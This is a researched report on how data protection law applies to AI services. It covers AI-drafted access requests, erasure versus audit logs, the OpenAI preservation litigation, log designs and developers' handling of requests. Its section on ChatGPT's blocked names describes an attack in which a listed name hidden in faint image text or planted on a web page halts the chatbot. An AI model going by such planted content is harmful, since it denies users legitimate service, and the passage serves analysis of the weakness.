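The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes letters that are long, repetitive and unclear. They may ask for material of little value, mix several rights with complaints about service, or cite foreign laws or non-existent court cases. None of this makes a request invalid if the person is clearly asking for their own information. The ICO compares AI to a spell checker or grammar tool.

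The usual deadlines apply. Length, repetition and incorrect legal references do not make a request complex enough to justify an extension. Judge-Raza and Parsons advise organisations to record the actual difficulty of finding or reviewing the information. If a request is unclear, the organisation may ask what the person wants, and this pauses the deadline until they answer. It may not use the question to push them into asking for less for its own convenience.

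AI-drafted letters often ask for metadata, such as when someone opened a file. Judge-Raza and Parsons note that metadata can be personal data when it identifies a person, but that organisations do not have to search every technical log. This matters to chatbot operators, whose system logs may contain thousands of entries about one user. They have to make a reasonable search and be able to defend where they stopped.

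A genuine request can also cause a leak, because an AI-drafted letter may, as the ICO warns, contain false contact details. If the software makes up a postal address and the organisation replies to it, the request sends someone's data to a stranger, much as the impostors' letters did in the field experiments. The ICO advises organisations to compare the address with the contact details on record and, if in doubt, to confirm it with the person. To guard against fraudsters who use AI to produce false identity documents or letters of authority, it likewise advises contacting the person whose data it is.

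An organisation can still refuse an AI-drafted request as manifestly unfounded or excessive. The ICO recognises that people can use AI to generate repeated or disruptive requests, but using AI is not evidence that someone keeps repeating a request or means to harass the organisation. According to Judge-Raza and Parsons, the organisation must record its reasons for refusing and support them with facts, such as the same person's repeated requests or stated intent to harass it.

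Public bodies have noticed the same change in requests for official documents under freedom of information law, which is separate from data protection. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI may explain why many authorities received more requests in 2025. It also covers the possibility that a bot is sending requests with no person involved. An access request for personal data has to concern a particular individual, but an AI agent could send one to hundreds of companies on that individual's instructions.

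### What a rise in volume can show

Regulators' totals are the most regular figures available, but they don't measure abuse. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, received roughly 11,000 new cases from individuals in 2024, and access requests were the most common subject. These cases were questions or complaints, typically about an organisation that had answered late, incompletely or not at all. A rise could mean that more people are making requests, that organisations are getting worse at replying, or that AI has made it easier to complain to a regulator. Companies have no particular reason to report abusive requests, so the totals may not include them at all.

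A company's own count has a similar weakness, because the total doesn't show how many requests are abusive. Suppose a company receives 200 access requests in one year, four of them from people trying to manufacture compensation claims, and 600 the next year, when AI tools are in wide use. If the tools encouraged all requesters equally, twelve of the 600 are abusive and the share is still 2%. If the serial claimants were already sending the same letter to everyone, the number may still be four, and the share has fallen below 1%. If every additional request is abusive, the share is about two thirds.

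AI may help ordinary requesters more than serial claimants at the drafting stage. A person who sends the same request to a hundred companies needs only one letter, and Pavur sent his 150 with a short program in 2019. A chatbot most helps people who did not know that the right existed or how to word a request. But AI also makes it easier to answer the company's replies, complain to a regulator and draft a claim, which a serial claimant has to do separately for each company. The available counts do not show which effect is larger.

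The Court of Justice also held, in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (C-416/23), decided in January 2025, that the number of complaints a person makes does not by itself justify refusing to deal with them. A man had sent the Austrian data protection authority 77 complaints in about twenty months, many of them about unanswered requests. The authority refused to deal with a further complaint, relying on a rule for regulators that uses the same words as Article 12(5), "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Court held that the authority had to show an abusive intention. A person may make many complaints because they have dealt with many companies that broke the law.

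More useful figures would show how requests turned out. A company could count the requesters who demanded money, those who offered to withdraw in return for something, and those who sent the same request again after a full answer. Regulators could publish how many requests controllers refused as abusive and how many of those refusals the regulators upheld. A high rate of upheld refusals would be evidence that abusive requests are a problem, while a low rate would suggest that controllers were using the exception to avoid work.

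Even if every request is sincere, an organisation with three people to answer them cannot absorb a threefold increase, and the delays will harm requesters too. The remedy is to make requests easier to answer. A chatbot service that lets users download their conversations after logging in can serve many more of them with little extra work. Letting staff refuse broad or badly written letters would also reduce the workload, but would mostly harm people who needed help writing them.

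## Can an erasure request destroy an audit trail?

An erasure request can lawfully remove part of an audit trail if it arrives before anyone has complained and no law requires the operator to keep the logs. There appears to be no documented case of a request under data protection law doing this to an AI system's records. The closest example is a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which US news organisations made allegations about chats that users had deleted or set not to be saved. Deletions made on request leave little trace, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

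### What a controller may refuse to erase

Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure does not apply to the extent that the controller needs the data for certain purposes. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists them: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research and statistics; and legal claims. National law can add to these, as Section 60 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 does. An operator that wants to keep AI logs will usually rely on a legal obligation or on legal claims.

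The legal obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state. Neither a company's own retention policy nor an order from an American court is enough. The obligation must also cover the data in question, so a duty to keep invoices for the tax office does not justify keeping the chats the customer paid for.

The exemption for legal claims covers the "establishment, exercise or defence" of a claim, and that wording doesn't require a lawsuit to have started. An operator that has received a complaint about a user can therefore keep the relevant entries before anyone sues. The exemption is a much weaker justification for keeping every user's logs because somebody might sue one day, since on that reading no controller would ever have to erase anything.

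Sometimes the operator needs no exemption because the requester has no ground for erasure. Suppose it keeps sign-in records for 90 days to detect stolen accounts, with legitimate interests as its legal basis. A user who wants them erased sooner must object to the processing, and the operator may keep the records if it has overriding reasons. The GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so the operator has a good argument for keeping them for the full 90 days.

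Article 17(3) permits a controller to refuse an erasure request but does not oblige it to keep the records, and an operator whose own failings appear in the logs may be happy to grant the request. Preventing that requires another rule that makes the operator keep them. Under Article 18, for example, a person who needs data for a legal claim can demand that a controller keep it even if the controller no longer needs it. A victim can use this only for data about themselves, which may be a small part of the log.

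### The logging duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules of this kind for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its sale and check how it operates in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The Act doesn't prescribe a format for the records or, for most systems, specific fields (Help Net Security, *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*).

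The EU AI Act requires the logs of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The verifier's identity is personal data about an employee, and an officer who confirmed a false match would have a motive for wanting their name removed.

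The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, "unless provided otherwise" in other law, in particular data protection law. Article 19 covers providers, who develop the system or have it developed, and Article 26(6) covers deployers, who use it in their work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces Article 19, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the European Commission's help site for the Act, has the full wording of Article 26.

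The rules look circular because the AI Act's duty to keep logs gives way to data protection law, while the GDPR's right to erasure gives way to legal obligations, which would include the AI Act's. The better reading is that the duty to keep logs prevails over an erasure request for the first six months. The GDPR exempts data that a controller must keep by law, so it does not "provide otherwise", as the AI Act's exception requires. If it did, anyone recorded in a log could cancel the duty by requesting erasure, and the six-month minimum would mean very little. After six months, refusing erasure is harder to justify, because the operator must show that a longer period suits the system's purpose.

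No court appears to have ruled on this. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, an operator that refuses an erasure request cannot cite the AI Act as its legal obligation. It has to rely on a specific legal claim, on another law such as the record-keeping rules for financial firms, or on an overriding interest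 in security.

These duties will not apply to many AI agents even after 2027, because a general assistant that books travel or writes code is not high-risk unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes.

### One user, one agent and a request to delete everything

Suppose that in March 2027 a man in Germany uses a general-purpose AI agent that works through his email account. He tells it to write to 40 customers of a furniture shop, pose as the shop and give them a new bank account number. Three of them pay him a total of €6,000. On 20 March one of the three complains to the agent's operator. On 25 March the man asks the operator to delete everything it holds about him.

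The operator has a month to reply. It cannot rely on the AI Act to keep the records, but it already knows of a dispute in which it might be a defendant. It should assess each record separately, because Article 17(3) of the GDPR exempts records from erasure only where keeping them is necessary.

| Record | What the operator should do | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, outputs and agent actions in the fraud | Keep | Legal claims | Until claims expire, normally the end of 2030 |
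| Safety alerts about those actions | Keep | Legal claims; they show what the operator knew | Same |
| Name, email address and internet addresses used in those sessions | Keep with the fraud records, erase elsewhere | Nobody could attribute the actions without them | Same |
| Conversations about other things | Erase | No exemption applies | Within the month |
| Marketing profile | Erase | No exemption applies | Within the month |
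| Invoices | Keep | German tax law | Eight years, to the end of 2035 |
| The 40 customers' details | Keep what the claims require | The data is about other people, so his request does not cover it | Until claims expire |
| Copies of his chats in files for future training | Erase | The claims do not require a training copy | Within the month |
| The request and the reply | Keep a short record | Proof that the operator followed the law | Until he can no longer bring a claim about it |

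The year 2030 comes from German civil law, which generally gives people three years to sue. The period starts at the end of the year in which they learned of the harm and who caused it, so it starts later for a customer who doesn't learn the man's name until 2028. The operator should move the retained records out of its ordinary systems, let only the staff handling the dispute see them, and tell the man what it has kept and why. Whether it must also alter a model already trained on his chats is a separate technical problem.

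The outcome changes if he asks earlier, say on 10 March, and nobody complains until late April. Unless a safety alert has drawn attention to the emails, the operator has no particular claim in view and must erase the conversations. The customers still have the emails and their bank can trace the payments, so he may still be caught. But the logs were the best evidence of whether he told the agent to pose as the shop or the agent did so on its own, and of whether the operator ignored a warning. If he blames the agent, it may be impossible to prove him wrong.

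A short delay before permanent deletion would help. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's account at once and schedules its permanent deletion within 30 days, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025). Under that policy, a complaint made by 9 April would still have saved the evidence in this example. The delay does honest users little harm if the operator doesn't use the data for anything else in the meantime.

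### People who removed accurate records

Outside AI, there is good evidence that people misuse similar rights to remove true information. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets victims of identity theft clear fraudulent debts from their credit files. A credit bureau must block a disputed debt within four business days of receiving proof of identity, an official identity theft report and a statement that the debt isn't the person's own. In "credit washing", people falsely report their own debts as identity theft to have them removed.

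Credit repair companies have carried out credit washing for customers, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2022 it sued Turbo Solutions, which traded as Alex Miller Credit Repair, and alleged that the company had filed fake identity theft reports on the government's website. The FTC received about 650,000 identity theft reports in 2019 and more than 1.1 million in 2024. Real identity theft has also been common, and these figures, the main official ones, do not measure how much credit washing there is because they do not separate false reports from true ones.

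The requester in these cases is usually the real account holder, so an identity check does not help. A bureau may cancel a block if it finds that the person misrepresented the facts, but it has only a few days to investigate before it must act. A user could similarly tell an AI operator that a thief was using the account. The GDPR handles such disputes more carefully. Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of data can have its use restricted while the controller checks it, which preserves the evidence during the investigation.

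Reputation firms offer a similar service for news articles and search results. Eliminalia, a Spanish company, promised to erase its clients' pasts from the internet, and some of those clients had criminal convictions. In 2023 the journalists' consortium Forbidden Stories and its partners reported, based on about 50,000 internal Eliminalia documents, that the company had sent false copyright complaints to get critical articles taken down and had flooded search results with flattering fake news. Qurium, a Swedish foundation that hosts websites for journalists, had earlier found that complaints sent under false names, some citing the GDPR, came from Eliminalia.

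Eliminalia mostly needed a web host or search engine to decide that removing a page was easier than examining the complaint, rather than to win a legal argument. Article 17(3) exempts data needed for freedom of expression, and the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 5/2019* (2019) explain how a search engine should apply the exemptions, but an exemption protects a page only if somebody invokes it.

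In both kinds of case, the underlying record often survived elsewhere. The lender still had its own account of the debt, and an article removed from search results might remain on the newspaper's site. An AI agent's log, however, may exist only on the operator's servers.

### Chats that users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. ChatGPT's conversation logs could show how often it reproduced the articles. In January 2025, the Times and other newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting the logs.

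In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first declined to order "wholesale preservation". On 13 May 2025, however, she ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete (Wang, 2025). When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, Wang repeated a question she had put to its lawyers in January. She had asked whether it would be "directly the problem" if a ChatGPT user who had found a way around the New York Times's paywall heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete all their searches.

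That user would be misusing deletion in the sense at issue here, but the user was hypothetical. OpenAI (2025) replied that the newspapers were only guessing that people who delete chats are more likely to have infringed copyright. It noted that by the newspapers' own estimate only 0.006% of the data might be relevant, which would be about 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. It compared the order to forbidding all Gmail users from deleting any email in case some of them had copied a newspaper article.

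OpenAI's main objection concerned users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. People tell ChatGPT about their income, their wedding vows and their companies' confidential plans, and OpenAI had promised to let them delete those conversations. It also complained of the cost of building new storage. It offered instead to preserve the logs of particular accounts if the newspapers had evidence against them. To see whether deletion made a difference, it proposed comparing two random samples of conversations, one including conversations it would normally have deleted.

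District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June 2025. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He did not find that any user had deleted data for that reason.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most business customers who use OpenAI's models through its API. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans, and business customers whose contracts require OpenAI to store nothing. On 26 September 2025, the obligation to keep new data ended under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated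 in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly ninety web domains that the newspapers had named, wherever the users were.

The exception for Europe avoided the question of whether OpenAI could lawfully keep every European user's deleted chats. An American court order does not count as a legal obligation under Article 17(3), so OpenAI would have had to argue that it needed the chats for legal claims, which would have been difficult to show for the overwhelming majority of them. Preserving the named accounts is much easier to justify, and it is close to what OpenAI had suggested in May.

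The court later gave the newspapers access to some of the logs. In January 2026, Stein affirmed an order that OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

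On 9 July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying evidence. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations that users had deleted or had set ChatGPT not to keep. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after Wang's order, and that it had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20-million sample, about 5%, because the originals were gone. In February, Wang had remarked on an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

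These are one side's claims. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. In 2025, OpenAI told the court that its users, not the company, had chosen to destroy conversations. No ruling on the motion appears to have been published. The motion describes losses through a product's delete button and privacy settings, but it does not identify anyone who used an erasure request to hide wrongdoing.

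The court ordered a test on deleted data, which could have shown whether people who delete their chats differ from those who don't. OpenAI searched the tables where it keeps recent logs until it deletes or compresses them. The public version of the motion blacks out the result.

### Logs that can lose a person and stay useful

An operator can reduce the conflict between erasure and accountability by designing its logs so that it can delete one person's data without damaging the rest. Three techniques are common, and a system can combine them.

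**Hash chains** make tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can calculate the text from the fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each fingerprint covers the current entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃)

Here *H* is the hash function, *e*₃ is the third entry, *h*₂ is the fingerprint from the second step, and ‖ means joining the two. If someone alters *e*₃, the recalculated *h*₃ and all later fingerprints no longer match the recorded ones. The operator could still rewrite an entry and recalculate the whole chain, so it must regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor.

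This answers a problem that Help Net Security describes, in which a regulator asks an operator to prove that nobody has modified a six-month-old log. But a simple chain also breaks when the operator lawfully erases an entry. To avoid this, the operator first takes a separate fingerprint of each entry together with a long random number, called a *salt*, and builds the chain from those fingerprints:

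*c*₃ = *H*(*r*₃ ‖ *e*₃), then *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *c*₃)

The operator stores each entry and its salt in an ordinary database. To erase the third entry, it deletes *e*₃ and its salt *r*₃ but leaves the commitment *c*₃ in the chain. An auditor can still confirm that the other entries are unchanged and that a third entry once existed.

The salt protects entries that are easy to guess. Without a salt, if an entry held only a ten-digit phone number, an ordinary graphics card could compute the fingerprints of all ten billion possibilities within a minute and find the match. A long random salt prevents this once the operator has deleted it. Someone who received a copy of the entry and its salt before the deletion can still prove that the copy is genuine. In the furniture shop example, an operator that had sent the victim a certified extract could erase its own copy, and the victim would still have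 usable evidence.

With **pseudonymised identifiers**, the operator gives each user a random code, say P-7731, and writes only the code in the log. A separate table, which few staff can open, links codes to names. When a user requests erasure, the operator deletes their row in the table. Investigators can still see that one user sent 40 similar emails in an hour, and can use this to improve the agent's safeguards, but they can no longer tell from the log whose account it was.

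The technique works well for structured fields such as times and types of action. It works badly for conversations, because people type their names, addresses and employers into them. Removing these details by machine can also ruin the evidence. In its case, OpenAI used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions in the sample of 20 million conversations, and Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI later produced a version with fewer redactions.

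**A separate encryption key for each user** lets an operator erase data that is spread over many copies. The operator encrypts each user's entries with that user's secret key before writing them to the log, so every backup contains only the encrypted text. To erase a user's data, the operator destroys the key, which makes all the copies unreadable at once. A hash chain built over the encrypted text remains intact.

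With a single key, however, the operator can only erase everything or nothing. In the fraud example, it would have to keep the man's private conversations along with the fraud records, or lose both. Using one key for each conversation solves this, but gives the operator many more keys to manage. Entries that involve two people are harder. If the operator encrypts an entry with one person's key, that person's erasure request can destroy a record the other needs. If either person's key can open the entry, it remains readable after one of them has asked for erasure. Deletion also fails if the operator forgets a backup of the keys.

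| Design | Evidence that survives erasure | Evidence that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain over salted fingerprints | Order and number of entries; proof that the others are unaltered | Content of the erased entry, unless someone has a copy |
| Pseudonymised identifiers | What happened, when, and which actions had the same author | The author's identity |
| One key per person | Number, size and timing of the entries, if the log records them openly | All content under that key |

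Data left behind after an erasure may still legally count as personal data. In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board treats encrypted personal data as personal data, and warns that encryption that is secure now may not remain so for as long as the data exists. It takes a similar view of hashes of personal data. A hash may remain after an erasure only if the controller has deleted everything that could link it to the person, including the original data and any salt or key.

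The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on pseudonymisation, adopted in January 2025 according to a press release reposted by Europrivacy, support the same conclusion. Deleting the table that links codes to names does not automatically make a log anonymous, because the remaining entries may still identify someone. The Board has since published *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation.

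A salted fingerprint has a good chance of counting as erased once the original and the salt are gone, but a pseudonymised log full of free text does not. Destroying an encryption key falls between the two, and an operator that relies on it should also set a date for deleting the encrypted text.

None of these designs helps the operator decide whether to erase an entry. If the operator grants the wrong request, a hash chain will show that an entry is missing, and perhaps when it disappeared, but the content is gone. The most important safeguard is a short waiting period in which someone checks for open complaints and safety alerts before the operator deletes the entry or destroys the key.

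## What happens when AI developers receive these requests

Large AI developers answer requests about account data quickly and refuse very few. Requests about training data achieve much less, because developers say they cannot pick out one person in it. When a chatbot gives false information about someone, developers mainly offer to block the answer, which leaves the model unchanged.

### Account data

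OpenAI received almost 2.5 million requests from users worldwide in 2024, according to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026).

| Request | Received | Completed in whole or in part | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1,633,986 | 1,633,452 | 534 | 0.03% |
| Deletion | 751,976 | 739,248 | 12,728 | 1.7% |
| Correction | 76,626 | 75,560 | 1,066 | 1.4% |

OpenAI took less than 72 hours on average to respond. At that speed and volume, software must have handled most of the requests, probably for users who had logged in. OpenAI refused deletion requests about fifty times as often as access requests. The only reason it gives, as an example, is that it may be unable to verify the account. It doesn't publish how many requests concerned training data or how many it only partly completed.

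Some exceptions to deletion affect audit trails. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, says the company may keep content or accounts banned for breaking its rules, data covered by a subpoena, and payment records beyond its usual 30 days. OpenAI also keeps a record of the erasure request itself. A user already banned for fraud therefore can't rely on an erasure request to remove the evidence.

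Google sends some conversations with its Gemini chatbot to human reviewers and keeps those conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google detaches chats from the user's account before it passes them to outside reviewers. The retained chats may show what someone asked Gemini to do but not who asked, so the user doesn't get full erasure and an investigator may not get a usable record.

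### Finding one person in the training data

In April 2024 noyb complained about OpenAI on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. When he asked for his data, OpenAI sent only account information and nothing from the training data, according to datenschutz notizen.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells people who ask that it does not link the personal data in its training material to particular people, which limits its ability to find data about any one requester. It invites them to send their name, email address, screenshots, the prompt they used and any web addresses cited in the answer.

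The explanation is only partly convincing, because a developer that keeps its training files can search them for a phrase. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text and finds exact matches for the answers of the institute's models within seconds. If a request included an unusual name and a web address, the developer could probably find the right page.

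Requests are harder to answer when the person has a common name. Searching for "David Mayer" would return passages about many men, and sending them all to one David Mayer would disclose the others' data. A developer that declines an access or erasure request because it cannot identify the person must reconsider if they supply enough information to be identified. It cannot decline an objection for this reason.

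Training data can also be evidence. Anthropic decides how long to keep it based partly on the time needed to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". If a developer erased a document that had taught a model something harmful, it would be harder to find out why the model misbehaved.

### Explaining an automated decision

A person who cannot get access to the training data may still be entitled to know how a computer reached a decision about them. Companies sometimes refuse to explain by claiming that the method is a trade secret, as Uber and Ola did with some of the drivers' requests. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which then gave the customer too little information about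 how the check worked.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The judges suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a lender's software refuses someone who earns €1,900 a month, for example, the lender could tell them that it would have accepted an income of €2,100, without revealing the rest of the calculation.

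If a company believes that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule in such cases, but the Court held that national law may not decide the outcome in advance.

The concern about trade secrets has some basis. Suppose a credit score is a simple sum:

score = *a* × income + *b* × debts + *c* × years at the same address + *d*

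Four applicants who pooled their personal data and scores would have four equations for the four unknowns *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and could usually work out the formula. A competitor could recruit them, though commercial scoring is more complicated and would take many more applicants. No case of this appears to be on record. The Court's procedure lets a regulator consider the risk without denying every applicant an explanation.

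The ruling matters less for general chatbots, because the right is limited to automated decisions with serious effects. Anthropic states that it makes none.

### Correcting false statements

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The crimes were invented, but ChatGPT had his home town and the number of his sons right. noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian regulator on his behalf and said OpenAI had sent him only a template reply. The complaint asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) until its answers about him were accurate.

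By then ChatGPT had stopped giving the false answer. noyb attributes the change to an update that lets ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Holmen still feared that the model had retained the story. The technology news site The Decoder could not reproduce it in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The site also lacked the full chat history, so it could not rule out that earlier prompts had influenced the answer. It is therefore unknown how often ChatGPT told the story to anyone else.

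The complaint is still pending after 20 months, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the case, according to noyb. The regulators may first have to decide whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data. Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a good case on that test because ChatGPT presented the invented murders as news.

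Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for not informing people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because it decided that Italy lacked the authority to judge OpenAI. It did not find that OpenAI had acted lawfully, the trade news site PPC Land reports. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in total and none still in force.

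People can ask OpenAI to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's answers, whether or not they have an account. They must send links to chats in which the information appears, detailed reasons and proof of identity, according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. OpenAI then weighs factors such as the person's public role, the age of the information, any criminal conviction and the public interest.

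These requirements would stop many impostors but would do less to stop someone who wants to hide a true story about themselves. OpenAI judges accuracy from the requester's evidence and states that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It does not mention consulting anyone else, such as the newspaper that published the story. The outcome therefore depends largely on how seriously its staff take the public interest, as it did with the web hosts that received Eliminalia's complaints.

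### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that any mention of "David Mayer" ended the conversation with an error. They soon found five other names with the same effect. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* confirmed two of the five, both names of law professors, in its own tests. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the practice to an Australian mayor, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* looked for the reason each name was blocked.

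| Name | What happened | Likely reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert who explained on X in 2023 how to use the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data about him deleted | Privacy request |
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery | Defamation complaint |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor who wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him; he filed no lawsuit | Defamation complaint, made publicly |
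| David Mayer | A name that many people share | Error, according to OpenAI |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor who had not asked for a block | Unknown |
| David Faber | No explanation found | Unknown |

Only Scorza's name has a visible link to a privacy request, but that link is inferred, because OpenAI did not explain its list of blocked names. The evidence is better for Hood, because OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about him, and Ars Technica found his name blocked a few months later. A lawsuit did not always lead to a block, since ChatGPT still answered questions about Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

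The block was an output filter that ended the chat when the model's reply contained a listed name. The names did not end chats in OpenAI's API for developers, so the model itself could still produce them. 404 Media reports that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the chat, as a filter on replies would.

Outsiders could use the filter against other people. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of a mathematical equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who had uploaded it in good faith might not have understood why. Ars Technica suggested that a website owner could similarly stop ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a listed name to it, though it reported no test of this. The filter also caused problems for people who shared a listed name, even without an attack.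 For example, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

An attacker could do all of this without making a request, just by knowing a name on the list. But if a developer blocks a name each time it grants a removal request, every genuine request gives attackers another name to use, and blocking a common name affects the most people. A narrower filter would do less harm. For example, it could remove the false claim about Hood's conviction but still allow his name.

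OpenAI lifted its block on the name "David Mayer" in early December 2024, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It now asks requesters to identify the specific information they want removed. OpenAI does not explain how it keeps that information out of answers, and it doesn't appear to publish a list of blocked names, so outsiders can only find any names still blocked by testing.

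### Whether a model contains personal data

A filter may be all that a developer owes the requester if the model contains no personal data.

Developers tend to deny that models store data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, for example, says the company's models keep no copies of the text they learned from. Hamburg's data protection authority similarly argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that merely storing a language model is not processing personal data, and that people can therefore make requests about a system's inputs and outputs but not about the model itself.

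But models do sometimes repeat their training data. In 2023, Google researchers extracted some from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a word forever. OpenAI removes duplicate text before training to reduce this risk.

The European Data Protection Board took a position between these views in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, a developer must show that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

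If a model completes the sentence "Anna Berg's phone number is" with the correct ten digits in three out of ten attempts, its weights evidently contain her number, even though nobody could locate it in them. A random guess would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If the model gives a different wrong number each time, it probably doesn't contain hers. A developer could run such tests for people who complain, but not for everyone who appears on the web.

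The opinion calls for each model to be assessed separately, and it does not bind courts. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether a language model's weights are personal data. In September 2025, the Court held in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another that cannot identify anyone from it. By that reasoning, the answer might differ between a developer that still holds the training files and a business that only runs a downloaded model.

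Copyright courts have faced the similar question of whether a model contains copies of its training material. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. The cases concerned different models and different laws, but they suggest that judges will look for proof that a particular model can reproduce a particular work, which is close to the Board's test for personal data.

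### Objections at scale: Meta

Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts gave millions of people a reason to object at the same time. In 2024, Meta told the Irish regulator that it wanted to use adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, then paused the plan after the regulator identified problems, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training*. After the Board's opinion, Meta revised the plan and set a start date of 27 May 2025. It also gave users longer notice and an easier objection form, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*.

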